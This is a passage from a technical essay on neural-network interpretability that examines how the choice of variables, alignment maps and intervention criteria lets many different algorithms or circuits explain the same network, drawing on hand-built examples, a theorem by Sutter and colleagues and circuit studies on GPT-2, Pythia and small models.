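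Given this translation, we can work out what "set B₁ to 0" means in M*. In M, the edit fixes B₁ at 0 and leaves the rule for B₂ alone, so B₂ is still XNOR(A₃, A₄). Since D₁ equals B₁, D₁ must become 0. Since D₂ equals XNOR(B₁, B₂), it must become XNOR(0, B₂). This is 1 exactly when B₂ is 0, which happens when A₃ and A₄ differ. The edit to M* therefore has two parts:

- D₁ becomes 0;
- D₂ becomes XOR(A₃, A₄).

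On our input, XOR(1, 0) is 1, so C becomes 1, just as it did in M.

Interventions in M* can also be translated into M. Setting D₁ to 0 in M* leaves D₂'s rule unchanged. The corresponding intervention in M fixes B₁ at 0 and gives B₂ a new rule, which makes it 1 when exactly one of the two pairs matches. The change in B₂ compensates for the change in B₁, so the answer stays the same.

| Edit on input (1, 1, 1, 0) | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | C |
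|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "Set B₁ to 0" | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| "Set D₁ to 0" | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Supporters of M and M* can both accept this table and the corresponding tables for the other 15 inputs. They disagree about which edit changes only the record of whether the first pair matches. The edit in the middle row changes one variable in M but two in M*, and the edit in the last row changes two in M but one in M*.

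The translated edits are slightly more complicated than the derivation suggests, because each must take account of earlier ones. Suppose we have already set B₂ to 1 and now set B₁ to 0. D₂ must then become XNOR(0, 1), which is 0 whatever A₃ and A₄ are. Geiger and colleagues define the edits this way, so we can set B₁ and B₂ in either order and get the same result. The edits to M* therefore combine in the same way as ordinary interventions on M. This holds for any one-to-one change of variables.

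The table fits both descriptions, so it can't show whether a device wired like M* really computes its answer from B₁ and B₂. Many readers will still feel that it doesn't, and they may be right, but their reason must be that replacing the rule for D₂ is the wrong kind of edit, or that "XNOR(D₁, D₂)" is the wrong kind of variable. This is underdetermination by variable choice, and more interventions would only add rows that fit both descriptions.

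### Which actions count as basic?

Researchers usually say that an action intervenes on a variable if it affects other variables only through that one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that this definition is circular when the causal structure is in question. They imagine a box with knobs and dials. To tell whether a knob acts on only one dial's quantity, we have to know how the quantities affect one another, which is what we wanted to learn by using the knob.

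White-box access to a neural network is more like seeing a mechanical linkage of arms and hinges than seeing separate electrical components joined by wires. We can describe the linkage by the coordinates of a hinge and two angles, or by some other set of four numbers. Even though we can see every part move, which of these numbers a knob "acts on" depends on the set we chose, so seeing inside helps less than it may with the electrical components.

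Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest defining causal direction from a list of elementary actions. On their proposal, X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation.

They illustrate this with an urn of blue and red balls. The rules let a player swap a ball of one color for a ball of the other, or add or remove a red ball. Swaps change the number of blue balls but keep the total constant. Adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, then, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the rules let players add and remove blue balls instead, the direction of causation would reverse, even though the swaps would be the same. Whether a swap counts as an intervention on blue or on red therefore depends on what else the player may do.

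This dependence is odd, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia say themselves that it may be worrisome. Their view may go too far as a general account of causation, but it helps explain the disagreement over M and M*. M is the natural description if the list contains "set B₁" and "set B₂", and M* is the natural description if it contains "set D₁" and "set D₂".

The rules of an urn game and the equipment in a laboratory limit which actions are possible, and those limits can settle which actions are basic. A researcher with full access to a network can make any edit to any activations, so there are no such limits. Full access removes the hidden causes and missing experiments that are problems in other sciences, but it also removes this way of choosing variables. We could declare that overwriting one unit is the only basic action. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a similar policy for their box, speaking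 only of the effects of the knobs, but they object that it gives up on a causal understanding of what happens inside.

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) defends several criteria for preferring some variables to others, so the choice need not be arbitrary. But the results of the interventions don't supply those criteria, so they need a separate argument.

### Four choices inside a network

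Explaining a network with a high-level algorithm requires four choices about variables: how much detail to include, which activations count as which value, which units to group together, and whether to change variables first. Some of these choices cause much more trouble than others.

The least troubling way for two accounts to differ is in their level of detail. In the simplest account of the hand-built network for the two-pairs task, the four inputs directly determine the answer. A second account adds B₁ and B₂, as M does. A third also adds the four units of the second hidden layer, so B₁ now affects the answer only through those units. All three accounts agree with the network whenever we patch the variables they mention. They are also compatible with one another, since each is a more detailed version of the one before, much like adding *y* between *x* and *z*.

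Researchers can also disagree about which activations count as 0 or 1. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) defines a high-level variable by sorting the values of low-level variables into classes, and allows coarser classes that ignore causal information we don't care about. Suppose a unit's activation, between 0 and 1, equals the probability that a language model refuses a request. One researcher calls the unit "on" when its activation is above 0.3 and calls refusal "likely" when its probability is above 0.3. Another uses 0.7 for both. Each proposes that refusal is likely exactly when the unit is on, and each rule holds whatever activation we give the unit. At an activation of 0.5, the first researcher says the unit is on and the second says it is off. If they had agreed beforehand to call refusal likely above 0.5, only a threshold of 0.5 for the unit would have fit every intervention.

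Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. In the hand-built network, B₁ was 1 when the units u₁ and u₂ had equal values. We could instead have made it 1 only when both were zero. No ordinary input of 0s and 1s activates both units at once, so patching the pair can't distinguish the two readings, but overwriting both units with 1 can. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), this edit makes the network output 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which counts as no. Under the "equal values" reading, both pairs still match, so the algorithm wrongly answers yes. Under the "both zero" reading, it correctly answers no.

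Different ways of grouping the units can suggest different algorithms. For inputs of 0 and 1, u₁ is active when the first pair goes from 1 to 0, and u₂ is active when it goes from 0 to 1. The units u₃ and u₄ do the same for the second pair. M groups the units by pair, u₁ with u₂ and u₃ with u₄. We could instead group u₁ with u₃, to record which pairs fall, and u₂ with u₄, to record which pairs rise. If each group keeps the exact values of its units, and the rule for the answer is the network's own output formula, this account also passes every interchange intervention. In this account, the network detects falls and rises across both pairs but does not compute whether a particular pair matches.

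The second grouping needs the full formula. A simpler rule, which outputs yes when the total number of falls and rises is even, gets all 16 ordinary inputs right but fails under patching. If we copy u₁ and u₃ from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on (0, 1, 0, 1), the result has one fall and two rises, so the rule outputs no, but the network outputs yes. Interventions can therefore rule out a particular algorithm for a grouping even when they can't rule out the grouping itself.

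When we summarise groups of variables by their averages, even the apparent direction of causation can depend on which variables we change. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe four variables in which X₁ sets the value of Y₁, and Y₂ sets the value of X₂. In a network, X₁ and Y₂ could be units in an early layer, with Y₁ and X₂ in a later one. Suppose X is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y is the average of Y₁ and Y₂. A researcher who works with X₁ and Y₁ finds that adding 2 to X₁ raises both averages by 1, while changing Y₁ does nothing to X, and concludes that X causes Y. A researcher who works with X₂ and Y₂ concludes that Y causes X. Both would see why their conclusions differ if they looked at the four units separately, as with HDL and LDL.

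Changing variables is the hardest choice to settle, because no closer look at the units can help. Return to the two activations with y = h₁ + h₂, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, r₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The output y is now √2 × r₁. It has two direct causes among the original units but only one among the rotated variables, since r₂ has no effect on it. Both accounts give the right output for every edit to the layer, and we can turn either into the other without losing information. Rotating by intermediate angles gives further accounts, in which both variables affect y, but by different amounts.

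A rotation of two units has only one angle, but a rotation of *n* units has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 independent angles, which comes to 294,528 for a layer of 768 units. Rotations are only a small part of the one-to-one changes of variables that a researcher could try, since others can also stretch or bend the space of activations.

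## What follows if any choice of variables is allowed?

If researchers may use any one-to-one change of variables, they can no longer determine from interventions which algorithm a network runs. Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention.

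This relation's full name is "input-restricted distributed abstraction". "Distributed" means the match may use an alignment map in each hidden layer. "Input-restricted" means interventions copy in only values that the network reaches on some real input or after earlier interventions of the same kind. Inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meanings, so relabelling a wrong algorithm's answers cannot make it match the network.

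### What the theorem assumes

The five assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. Text qualifies, because every prompt is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, and so do digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every output. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes it the network's clear first choice.
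- The network is large enough. Each of the algorithm's variables needs its own unit, the units must follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer needs at least one unit to spare.
- The network gives the right output on every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild for a large language model. A model may be unable to output a few words, whatever its activations, but this seems rare in practice. The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is less obvious, since many networks discard information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

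When a network does lose information, interventions can still rule algorithms out. For inputs of 0 and 1, the two-pairs task can also be solved by comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then answering yes if the two comparisons agree. This works because both methods check whether the number of 1s is even. The hand-built network can't run this crossed algorithm in its first hidden layer under any alignment map. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) give that layer identical activations, but the first and third objects match only in the first input, so the activations can't determine whether those objects match.

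### How a map can supply the missing algorithm

A layer with two activations, *p* and *q*, shows where the theorem gets its power. Suppose a network for the two-pairs task has already found the answer by this layer. It sets *p* to 1 for yes and −1 for no, and it stores the input as a binary number:

q = 8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

The later layers output yes if *p* is positive, and they don't use *q*. M is the algorithm that records whether each pair matches (B₁ and B₂) and then compares the two records. We can find M here by changing variables, even though the network's computation looks like a poor match for it.

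The first new variable, z₁, is *q* with two intervals of the number line swapped. Numbers from 4 up to but not including 12 move down by 12, and numbers from −8 up to but not including 0 move up by 12. The first pair differs on exactly the inputs numbered 4 to 11, so z₁ is negative on exactly those inputs. Let z₂ equal *p* if z₁ is zero or more, and −*p* if z₁ is negative. We can recover *p* and *q* from z₁ and z₂, so the change of variables is one-to-one. Let B₁ be 1 when z₁ is zero or more, and let B₂ be 1 when z₂ is positive.

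We can now repeat the test that the hand-built network passed:

| Run | p, q | z₁, z₂ | B₁, B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | −1, 11 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with z₁ patched | 1, 11 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | yes |

The patched run outputs yes, as M predicts. We copied only z₁, but the patch changed both *p* and *q*. The output changed only because the patch flipped the stored answer from no to yes. No real input produces *p* = 1 with *q* = 11, because the right answer for input 11 is no. The map translated the mixture of base and source into this unused state, which gives the output M predicts.

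The same layer can also run the crossed algorithm. We only have to rearrange the number line differently, so that z₁ is negative for inputs 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13.

The general proof uses the same method one layer at a time. Sutter and colleagues first choose new variables so that each one alone takes a different value for every hidden state (a complete setting of a layer's activations) the network reaches. This is possible because there are only countably many such states but uncountably many real numbers. Each new variable then identifies the whole run that produced it, including any earlier interventions, so we can look up the value that any variable of the algorithm should have. The spare unit in each layer serves the same purpose for variables from earlier layers.

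Patching combines pieces from different runs. Each piece identifies its run, so the combination determines what the algorithm should output. The map then translates the combination into an unused hidden state from which the later layers produce that output. If a hidden state clearly favours one output, so do all states close enough to it, because the later layers are continuous. Each output therefore has uncountably many hidden states, and the proof uses only countably many, so there are always enough unused ones. When the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof also requires later layers to keep these edited states distinct, which is a stronger condition than keeping real inputs distinct.

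To build the map, we have to know what the algorithm would answer after every patch and which activations make the network give that answer. Much of the algorithm's computation is therefore built into the map. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

### Would wider interventions help?

The theorem covers only patched values. Researchers can also overwrite activations with numbers that no input produces, which is how we separated two readings of B₁ in the hand-built network. But if all of an algorithm's intermediate variables are in one layer, a counting argument shows that these wider interventions on that layer don't help.

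Let h(x) be the layer's hidden state on input x, and let g(h) be the output that the later layers produce from hidden state h. Let V be the list of the algorithm's variables in this layer, with values v(x) on input x, and let a(V) be the algorithm's output. We need the following conditions:

- there are countably many inputs, and they reach distinct hidden states;
- the network and the algorithm both solve the task, and every output is the right answer to some input;
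- the algorithm's output depends only on V, and each variable in V has finitely many values;
- the layer has at least as many units as V has variables;
- uncountably many hidden states produce each output, as many as there are real numbers.

We can then build the map in four steps.

1. Give each variable in V its own new coordinate, and divide that coordinate's number line into one interval for each value of the variable. For a variable that is 0 or 1, negative numbers can stand for 0 and the rest for 1. Any leftover coordinates stand for nothing. Every point z in the new coordinates now stands for a setting V(z), and therefore for an output a(V(z)).
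2. Sort the hidden states by the output they produce, and sort the points by the output they stand for. For each output, there are as many hidden states as points, because both sets are as large as the set of real numbers.
3. Pair each hidden state h(x) that an input reaches with its own point standing for v(x). The two belong to the same output, because the network and the algorithm both answer x correctly.
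4. For each output, pair off the remaining hidden states with the remaining points. Removing a countable set from either side doesn't change its size, so a one-to-one pairing exists.

If φ is the resulting map from hidden states to points, then for every hidden state h, reached or not,

g(h) = a(V(φ(h)))

Any edit to the layer, whether a patch, an ablation or an arbitrary overwrite, puts the network into some hidden state. The map assigns that state a setting of V, and the algorithm gives the same output as the network for that setting. So no edit to this layer can refute the algorithm.

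We can see why the argument needs its conditions by dropping them. If two inputs shared a hidden state but had different values of V, step 3 would have to pair one state with two points, as happened with the crossed algorithm in the hand-built network. If the network got an input wrong, that input's hidden state and point would belong to different outputs. The map for *p* and *q* already satisfies the equation except when *p* is exactly 0 and z₁ is negative, and the pairing in step 4 can repair those cases.

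The result covers only variables in a single layer. With variables in several layers, wider interventions might rule out more algorithms, because different hidden states that no input reaches can produce the same state in a later layer.

The map in this argument need not be continuous, so a tiny change in one activation could flip every variable in the algorithm. The argument also gives no method for finding the map from examples. Most of the pairing in step 4 is arbitrary, and no finite set of tests would reveal it.

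Real computers also store activations with limited precision, so a layer has finitely many states and the counting argument doesn't apply literally. But a layer can still have enough states to allow contrived maps. A layer of 768 units with 16 bits each has about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible states, far more than the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. A large group of units could therefore give every prompt its own value, although a single 16-bit unit could not.

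### Can researchers find such maps in practice?

The theorem would matter little to working researchers if nobody could find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The identity map keeps the original units, so the search can only choose which units to match. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the activations. The non-linear map is a neural network that can bend the space of activations but remains one-to-one because it is built from reversible steps.

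The first experiment used a version of the two-pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers. Networks with three hidden layers of 16 units solved it with over 99% accuracy. The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. Orthogonal maps fitted M well in the early layers, but the IIA fell substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. A researcher who saw only the results for the identity and orthogonal maps might conclude that the network computes B₁ and B₂ early and then merges them into an answer.

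The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about matching pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

A more telling experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task had three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm, And-Or, checks the middle pair separately from the outer two. The other, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the two intermediate results of And-Or-And in its second layer. In that layer, identity and orthogonal maps gave And-Or-And a perfect score and And-Or only about 75%. Non-linear maps, which are more flexible, almost completely erased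 the difference. When the researchers trained a network on And-Or instead, non-linear maps again gave both algorithms perfect scores.

The same thing happened in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm, ABAB-ABBA, has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect or nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size.

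The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. An algorithm that solves a task can't be a causal abstraction of a network that fails it, since their outputs differ even without interventions. The high scores are possible because IIA measures accuracy only on patched runs. If we patch a sentence with its own value, a one-to-one map returns the original activations, and the model gives its ordinary answer. An untrained model would fail many such tests, but randomly chosen pairs almost never match a sentence with itself. Reporting the model's accuracy without interventions alongside its IIA would expose this problem. It wouldn't help with the And-Or networks, which answered over 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly.

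### What happens on new inputs?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher has to learn one from a limited number of examples. For some algorithms this is very hard. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the two-pairs task that stores the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map. The non-linear map reached over 99% IIA on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%, even on the training examples.

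The network still contained the information about the first object, but in a form that was hard to use. In the third layer, the closest hidden states with the same values of B₁ and B₂ were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for states with different values. Training had pushed together the hidden states of inputs that differed only in ways irrelevant to the task. A map that separated them again would probably need far more capacity than the one tested. Training can therefore make one algorithm much easier to find than another, even when suitable maps exist for both.

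The Pythia models changed in a similar way during training. An eight-layer map fitted ABAB-ABBA almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-weight model's ability to do the task, which first appeared around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but say they can't formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, and *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can also link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable.

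Testing on new names best separated the trained models from the untrained ones. In the main tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the researchers could no longer find a working alignment in the untrained 410-million-weight model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked reasonably well. The untrained model's earlier score had therefore depended on names that also appeared in the training sentences.

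### From rocks to neural networks

A similar problem came up earlier in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. John Searle similarly suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. Roughly, a rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label them with the states that any program passes through. If such a labeling were enough to implement a program, saying that a brain or a computer runs a particular program would tell us almost nothing about it.

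Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the right ways, including in situations that never arise. Labels attached to a rock's history don't meet this standard.

The theorem about neural networks is harder to dismiss, because its maps correctly predict the results of a whole class of interventions. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a stronger version of the old triviality argument. It might still fail Chalmers's requirement about parts if a coordinate such as z₂, which depends on both *p* and *q*, does not count as a part. A network's hidden units seem like better candidates, but accepting only them would also exclude the harmless rotations that researchers used to find algorithms in trained networks.

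### Does generalisation answer the triviality charge?

Geiger and colleagues accept that, if any map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They keep this permissive definition because even a contrived map gives us real control over the network. With it, we can find an edit for every result the algorithm predicts, and change one of the algorithm's variables without changing the others. They deny that a true claim of implementation is always a good explanation. Researchers usually also want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training.

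Suppose a child can solve the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does this using M, we should expect success with arrows pointing up and down too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart, because the arrows only have to enter the same comparison. If the child fails, we should conclude that what we called B₂ recorded sameness of faces rather than sameness in general.

The contrived map for *p* and *q* makes no such prediction. Suppose the network also learns to handle arrows and assigns numbers from 16 upwards to inputs that contain them. Our rearrangement doesn't change those numbers, so z₁ is always positive for these inputs, and we would read every first pair as matching. Patching z₁ from an input with two different arrows into an old input would then give the wrong answer. To fix this, we would have to look up the new inputs and rearrange the number line again.

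There is some evidence that better-chosen variables help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one example, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant changes the currency. They argue that such predictions succeed when the algorithm's variables match the way the network processes new inputs.

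This is a good reason to distrust the contrived maps, and the test with new names supports it. But generalisation can't restore uniqueness by itself. The And-Or and And-Or-And scores also came from inputs that the maps had not trained on, and both algorithms passed. A harder test might separate them, but someone has to decide which new inputs matter. Adding those inputs to the original list still leaves it countable, so some map fits them all as long as the network meets the other assumptions on the longer list. A generalisation test checks whether a map learned from some inputs also works on others, and the result depends on the search method as well as the network.

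Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task. They also grant that if we only want to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one network at one time, it is hard to see what we could demand beyond an alignment that passes the intervention tests. For that purpose, M and the crossed algorithm can be equally good explanations of the layer containing *p* and *q*, even though the later layers only check whether *p* is positive.

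## How much of the non-uniqueness found in experiments comes from variable choice?

Researchers who look for a second explanation of a network's behaviour usually find one, and in networks small enough to draw on paper they have found thousands. But we can't tell from the count why there are so many, and most of the possible reasons have nothing to do with the choice of variables.

To separate the reasons for non-uniqueness, we can hold the variables fixed, allow every intervention on them, and see which rival explanations remain. If an intervention that nobody ran would refute one of the rivals, the criterion used to accept it was too weak, and this is underdetermination by evidence. Sometimes the rivals are all true together because the network can produce the behaviour in several ways, which is redundancy. Rivals may also differ only in their labels, such as which of two states they call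 1. Any disagreement not explained by these three reasons is underdetermination by variable choice.

### Four circuits in one small network

The hand-built network for the two-pairs task is a good place to try the test, because we can check every case. Its output, as before, is

max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

where *p* and *q* are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, and zero counts as yes. Two units in the second hidden layer hold *p* and *q*, and the other two supply |*p* − *q*|.

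The network still gets all 16 inputs right if we delete (set to zero) the unit that holds *p*, the unit that holds *q*, or both. This is because |*p* − *q*| is already zero exactly when *p* and *q* are equal, so the *p* and *q* units only change the size of the output when the answer is no. Deleting any other hidden unit causes errors. The network therefore has exactly four perfect circuits made of whole hidden units.

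All four circuits are correct as claims about which units are enough to solve the task. But the smallest one would be wrong as a claim that the *p* and *q* units play no part in the network's answer, because patching *q* alone can change that answer. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the network outputs 0.01, which means no. If we copy only the *q* unit's value from a run on (0, 0, 0, 1), the output becomes max(0, 1 − 0.99 × 2) = 0, which means yes.

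More varied inputs would also have distinguished the circuits. Suppose the objects are digits from 0 to 9, the first pair differs by 1, and the second differs by 3. Neither pair matches, so the right answer is yes, and the whole network gives it. Without the *p* and *q* units, the output is 2, which means no. Deleting just one of the two units also causes errors, so on these inputs only the whole network passes. The variables were the same throughout. The extra circuits came from testing few inputs and looking only at the answers.

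### Tens of thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues carried out exhaustive checks of this sort on very small networks trained on logic functions. For a network that computes XOR, they counted explanations in three ways:

| Count | What they held fixed | What they varied | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 perfect circuits | The neurons | Which neurons and connections to keep | Whether the output is right |
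| 45,543 interpretations, or 535.8 per circuit on average | The circuit | Which activations count as 0 or 1 | Activations on ordinary inputs, with no interventions |
| 159 perfect minimal mappings, for two algorithms | The algorithm | Which neurons stand for which variable | Interchange interventions |

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can score perfectly by getting four answers right. As in the hand-built network, patching the units a circuit leaves out would probably show that some of them affect the answer. Other circuits may reflect real redundancy. We can't determine from the scores how many of the 85 circuits belong to each group, because the scores measure only the output.

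Raw counts of circuits also grow when a network has idle neurons, which affect nothing. For each idle neuron, every perfect circuit without it has a second version that includes it, so twelve idle neurons would turn one circuit into 2¹² = 4,096. This makes it less striking that Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

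Idle or nearly idle neurons may also explain part of the effect of network size. Méloux and colleagues found many more explanations in larger networks, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also used small networks and logic functions, reports a significant increase in equivalent circuits as hidden layers grow. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

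Harder tasks seem to reduce non-uniqueness more. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations tended to fall, though not to one. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* similarly reports that circuits became more redundant as tasks became simpler, while the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway. So finding many circuits doesn't show that a network has more than one causal pathway.

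The 45,543 interpretations are harder to classify. Each one specifies which activations of a neuron count as 0 and which as 1, and therefore which logic gate the neuron computes. The total gets so large because the choices for each neuron multiply. On XOR's four inputs, a neuron can take up to four different activations. With four, a single threshold can go in three places between them, and either side can count as 1, which gives six readings. Three such neurons have 6³ = 216 combinations, before we drop the ones that don't form a consistent chain of gates.

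Some of these differences are harmless. Calling a neuron's high state 0 instead of 1 changes only the name of its gate (AND becomes NAND, for instance). If the total counts both names separately, a circuit with three hidden neurons has 2³ = 8 versions of every interpretation.

Interventions would eliminate other interpretations. One way to compute XOR is to compute "A and not B" and "B and not A" and then combine the results. On ordinary inputs these intermediate values are never both 1, so the last gate could be either OR or XOR. If we force both values to 1, OR outputs 1 and XOR outputs 0. Méloux and colleagues compared interpretations only with activations on ordinary inputs, so both interpretations could remain in cases like this. Some interpretations would probably survive every intervention, as M and M* did, but we can't tell how many from the total.

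The 159 mappings are the best evidence in these experiments that variable choice produces non-uniqueness. They passed interchange interventions, and they are minimal, so idle neurons can't inflate the count. They also come from regrouping a few neurons and don't use the contrived maps that Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on.

Even so, 159 probably overstates the number of genuine rivals. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on unchanged, the algorithm's variable for that value has two correct locations, and the two mappings don't conflict. Overwriting the neurons with values that no input produces might also refute a few mappings.

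### A rule that needs two connections out of three

Researchers can't check every explanation of a pretrained language model because the model is too large, but they can test small groups of its components exhaustively. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with three connections in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to finish sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi with the right name.

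The three connections form a chain from the input to a block of neurons in the first layer, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output. The model has about 32,500 connections, but with all the others set to zero, it still picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

The chain looks like the essential mechanism, until we remove parts of it from the full model:

| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
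|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A chain breaks when it loses any link, but the full model can still do the task after losing any one of the three connections, so it must have other ways to do it. It evidently can't use them well once two or more of the connections are gone.

These statements are consistent, because all eight combinations follow one rule, which is that the model does the task when at least two of the three connections are intact. Running all eight tests settles how these removals affect accuracy, so the network's causal structure is determinate even though the network is redundant. If one researcher reports that the first and second connections are enough (alongside the rest of the model) and another reports the same for the second and third, both are describing the same rule.

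*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied the same approach to groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models were small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with one to two billion weights. Each question had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run on only the first step, which asks for the main character, the models often switched their answer to Simba.

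Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Usually, only a few of the 12 were needed. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Yavuz then looked for subsets that share no neurons but each flip the answer. Among the questions that the full group flipped, such subsets existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Additive effects can produce such subsets even if a model doesn't contain two separate mechanisms, and the neurons' effects did roughly add up. Suppose Scar leads by 3 points and patching each of 12 neurons lowers that lead by 0.8. Patching any four neurons then flips the answer, so there are 495 smallest subsets, and the group has room for three that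 don't overlap. If the lead is 6 points, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of that size have to overlap.

The data are consistent with this. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

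The disjoint subsets are different rows of one table, not rival accounts of the model. The table gives results for all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Yavuz selected these neurons for their effect, and others might matter too. But because every result in the table comes from the same 12 variables, variable choice can't be the source of the multiplicity within it.

### Can two circuits share almost nothing?

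More surprisingly, two larger circuits that Chen and colleagues examined for the same task share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. Each circuit picks the right name every time when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other has 1,289, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

The researchers found the second circuit by penalising the search for reusing connections from the first, but the search also finds different circuits without the penalty. When they ran it that way 20 times from different random starting points, the resulting circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy. Only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. With the penalty, the shared set shrank to 11.

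Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in the intact model. They distinguish this from backup heads, which are attention heads that take over only when researchers disable the main ones. Their evidence shows that good searches don't always converge on one set of connections, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses both circuits as separate routes.

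One of the researchers' own results suggests that the second circuit is not an independent route. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the rest of the model disrupts the second circuit when the first is missing. The search also makes such a drop more likely, since it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. A useful next step would be to remove the first circuit but put the shared connections back.

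The criterion for accepting a circuit also matters a great deal. Edge Pruning, another search method, can look for circuits that give the right name or for circuits that match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4% under the first criterion and 34% under the second, which is stricter. On a second task, completing descriptions of computer code, the stricter criterion raised the overlap from 10.9% to 34.4%. A weak criterion therefore accounts for a good part of the multiplicity, but even the stricter one left circuits with most of their connections different.

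Whether the short chain is indispensable also depends on which inputs count as one task. When Chen and colleagues removed the chain's three connections from circuits they had already found, average accuracy on the whole task fell to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched for each order separately, they found accurate circuits that avoided all three.

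*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about circuits in a very small network, describes a similar tie that is easier to explain. One set of neurons scored best in its tests, but every choice of connections among those neurons scored the same. The tests changed activations, and a neuron sends its activation along all its connections. Changing what one neuron sends to another while leaving its other connections unchanged might break the tie without any new variables.

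### Do different circuits compute different things?

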